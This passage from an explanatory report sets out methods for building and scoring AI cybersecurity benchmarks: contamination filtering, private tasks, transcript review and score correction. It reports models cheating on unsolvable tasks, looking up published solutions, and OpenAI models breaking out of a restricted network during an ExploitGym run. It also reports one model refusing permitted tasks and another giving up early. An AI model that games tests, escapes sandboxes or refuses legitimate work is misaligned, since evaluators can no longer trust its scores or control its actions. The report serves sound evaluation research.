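Exact copies are easy to find, but finding near-duplicates requires a similarity search and a somewhat arbitrary threshold. A threshold that is too strict misses copies with a few changed lines, while one that is too loose groups functions that merely do similar jobs. Instead of deleting every near-duplicate, builders can put each group entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data, so that both of OpenSSL's heartbeat functions, for example, end up on the same side. They also need to compare the test data with any other dataset used for training, as the BenchVul team did.

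Functions can be related without having similar text, so at a minimum, all functions changed by the same fix should be on the same side of the split between training and test data. If people will use the detector on unfamiliar software, each project should also be entirely on one side. If they want it to find future flaws, the test flaws should be newer than the training data. The results on JavaVulBench showed that the choice of split matters a great deal.

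Each of these restrictions leaves fewer examples. *From Lab to Reality* describes VentiVul, a test whose vulnerabilities were all disclosed after a cutoff date. Its builders went through the CVE entries in order of disclosure and read the reports, fixes and functions by hand, which is too slow for a large dataset. They kept the unrelated functions from the same files, so vulnerable functions are as rare in the test as they are for a user scanning those files. But they left out fixes that touched too many unrelated files or functions, so this test probably favours simpler flaws as well.

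A test built from recent vulnerabilities also becomes less trustworthy as newer models are trained. About 85% of the vulnerabilities in BountyBench became public in 2024 or 2025, which made them recent for the models of the time, but the newest models' training data could include descriptions of all of them.

### Filter the training data against the tests

Developers can also remove test material from a model's training data. Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026) explain in *MiST* how they did this for two security models. They built the models by further training Qwen, a family of open models, largely on AI-written rewrites of public sources such as CVE entries.

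Before generating the rewrites, they deleted the CVE entries that appear in two parts of CTI-Bench, a test of knowledge about security threats. They also deleted code whose fixing commit appears in PrimeVul's tuning or test data. After generating the rewrites, they compared all the new training text with the questions and answers in their benchmarks, ignoring capitalization and punctuation, and deleted any example that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark. The whole process removed about 3.8% of the examples.

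Suppose a benchmark question contains the sentence "the heartbeat code copies as many bytes as the incoming message claims to contain". The filter would delete a training example that quotes this sentence. It would keep one that reads "the server trusts the length that the sender supplies", although both reveal the same flaw.

This gap is especially serious for MiST because its training data consists largely of reworded documents. Deleting the original records first is therefore the more important step, since the AI can't reword a deleted record. Even then, another document in the collection might describe the same flaw. The filters also don't cover Qwen's original pretraining data. Because both models share that data, this matters less when comparing MiST with Qwen than when interpreting either model's score by itself.

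Filtering takes little effort and loses little data, but only the model's developer can do it. There also isn't good evidence of how much it changes scores. Ovadia and colleagues didn't train a version of their model without the filters, and some of the examples they deleted may have shared only harmless standard wording with a test.

### Write new tasks or keep them private

Solutions to live competition tasks are published within a few days. Keeping new tasks private protects them for longer. UK AISI, for example, has used a private set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks.

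Outsiders can't check private tests for errors. Researchers discovered the copies in VulRepair's dataset and the mismatched tasks in CyberGym because anyone could download the data. Similar errors in a private test might go unnoticed for years. CAISI suggests publishing the transcripts from a representative subset of tasks and keeping the rest of the test hidden. If that isn't possible, testers can describe how they ran the test and how they looked for cheating.

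Private tasks don't always stay private. To test a closed model, an outside tester usually has to send the tasks to the developer's servers and trust the developer not to train on them.

AI can produce new tasks much faster than people, but it may introduce a new artifact. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote vulnerable functions and fixes for BenchVul where a weakness type had too few real examples, and GPT-4o and a person then checked them. The public datasets contained only 21 examples of hard-coded passwords and keys, so at least 29 of BenchVul's 50 such examples must be artificial.

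The team then added 2,500 vulnerable functions from the same generator to UniXcoder's training data. Its accuracy on BenchVul rose from 77% to 87%, and its accuracy on hard-coded passwords and keys rose from 60% to 83%. None of the added functions was a copy of a test function, but UniXcoder may have learned the generator's style as well as the flaws. Scoring the real functions separately would show how much of the gain carries over to them.

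### Prove that each task can be solved

A model's failure at a task is evidence about its ability only if the task was possible. For every BountyBench flaw, the researchers' own attack proves that an agent can exploit it, and a working patch proves that an agent can repair it. The researchers checked both in the environment that the agents use.

This still doesn't guarantee correct grading. An agent's patch passes if it stops the reference attack and the program's other functions still work, so a patch that blocks only that attack might pass. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that several attacks per flaw would make the test more reliable, but each added attack takes more work.

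Wang and colleagues don't have a reference attack for every ExploitGym task, because writing one is extremely difficult. They see this as an advantage in one respect, because models are less likely to have memorised complete solutions. But it also means that nobody knows how many tasks are possible, which makes the scores hard to interpret. Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 of the 898 tasks, or 17%, with two hours for each. All the runs in the study together solved 239, so at least that many are possible. If the other 659 were all impossible, Mythos Preview would have solved 66% of the possible tasks. If 60–70% of the flaws are exploitable, as the creators later estimated, it solved 25–29% of them.

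A published solution can also help a model cheat. CAISI suggests that benchmark developers consider sharing solutions only on request.

### Read the transcripts

Reviewing transcripts, the logs of what a model wrote and did during a run, can reveal both undeserved passes and misleading failures. When UK AISI analysed 6,390 transcripts from nine models, it found that one model refused to engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. It mostly entered apologies into the tool for submitting flags, so its score was a poor measure of what it could have done. In ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 tasks, while the older Opus 4.6 solved 15. The transcripts showed that the newer model often stopped early because it had decided the flaw wasn't exploitable.

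Testers increasingly use AI reviewers because transcripts can be long. Many in the UK study were longer than 10,000 words. CAISI gives its reviewers a list of known ways to cheat on each benchmark, with examples. The reviewers also became more reliable when they had the intended solutions. Before that, they had wrongly flagged honest solutions to capture-the-flag tasks as cheating.

ExploitGym uses AI judges to check that each attack used the intended flaw, and it provides some evidence of their accuracy. Two of the researchers checked 58 successful attacks themselves. A judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with them on all 58, and one based on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56. The Claude judge wrongly accepted the other two attacks, which had used unrelated flaws.

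The judges' decisions lowered both models' scores considerably. Mythos Preview read the flag in 226 tasks, of which the judges accepted only 157, and GPT-5.5 read it in 210, of which they accepted only 120. For Mythos Preview, the Claude judge decided alone. If it wrongly accepts unrelated attacks as often as it did in the check (2 out of 28), only about 5 of the 157 accepted successes are wrong.

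Another way to measure cheating is to include tasks that have no honest solution, so that any model that passes must have cheated. CAISI describes an experiment by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic in which some leading models cheated on most such tasks.

Testers can also prevent some cheating. CAISI now runs coding tests offline, and its security tests allow internet access only for installing packages and visiting approved websites. Its rules for CVE-Bench used to ban agents from looking up any further details of the vulnerability. Agents may now download the target's source code, as a human researcher would, but not an analysis of the flaw. Network restrictions can still fail. Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026) reports that OpenAI models broke out of a restricted network during an ExploitGym run. Transcripts also can't rule out contamination.

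### Correct the score

Once testers have counted the impossible tasks and the passes that used published solutions, they can use the earlier formula to calculate a range for the real success rate. Suppose a model passes 120 of 200 tasks, for a raw score of 60%, and reviewers find that 10 of the 80 failed tasks are impossible and that 19 of the 120 passes used a published solution.

The success rate on the 190 possible tasks is then between 101/190 and 120/190, or 53–63%. The raw 60% is inside this range because the two errors partly cancel out.

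Leaving out the 19 tasks gives 101/171, or 59%. This is a reasonable middle estimate only if the tasks whose solutions the model looked up were about as hard as the others, and models may be more likely to look up solutions to hard tasks. Rerunning the 19 tasks without access to the solutions would be better. If the model then solved 12 of them, the estimate would be 113/190, or 59%.

The range of 53–63% covers only uncertainty about the lookups. If the 190 tasks represent a larger set of similar problems, sampling error adds about 7 points of uncertainty in each direction.

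### Retire tests that have worn out

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks in which a model fixes reported bugs in Python software. It isn't a security test, but it shows how a carefully checked benchmark can become less useful over time. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it, for reasons given in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

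At least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). One task was to add a feature to the code checker Pylint, but the tests required a function named exactly `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the task description, so a model could build the feature correctly and still fail.

Those 82 tasks are 16% of the benchmark. If none of them can be solved honestly, the highest honest score is about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, so any further rise could easily have come from memory rather than skill. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the approximate version of the software that had introduced it. OpenAI used another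 model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and all three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording for some tasks.

Checking the tasks that strong models fail is thus a convenient way to find broken ones, even after expert review. But testers who examine only failures will mainly find errors that lower scores, so they also need to check a sample of passes for errors that raise them.

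Retiring a benchmark makes it harder to compare new models with old ones, and the replacement may have similar faults. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, though it found some signs of contamination there too, fewer and milder than before. A less drastic option is to remove only the broken tasks, but this doesn't help with contamination. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page says that the group runs only the 484 tasks it has validated on its own systems, though it still marks the benchmark as flawed.

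### What an evaluation report should disclose

Even a well-built test can mislead readers who don't know how the testers ran it. ExploitGym's main results, for example, come from programs with standard protections turned off. When the researchers turned them on and reran the 157 tasks that Mythos Preview had solved, it solved only 45. Readers need the following information to interpret a score:

| What to disclose | What it helps readers judge |
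|---|---|
| Dates of the vulnerabilities and solutions, and the model's training cutoff | Whether the model could have seen the answers |
| Source of the labels, and the error rate in a hand-checked sample | How far wrong labels could move the score |
| Method of finding copies and splitting the data | Whether a trained detector could rely on memory |
| Examples that the filters removed | Which kinds of vulnerability are missing |
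| Number of tasks, attempts per task, and limits on time and cost | How precise the score is, and whether more effort might raise it |
| Internet access, rules, and protections on the target | Whether the model could look up answers, and how realistic the test was |
| Tasks that are impossible or have no reference solution | What a failure means |
| Refusals, looked-up solutions and unintended attacks, with the review method | How far the raw score could be from the real success rate |
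| For private tests, sample tasks and the names of any outside reviewers | How much readers have to take on trust |
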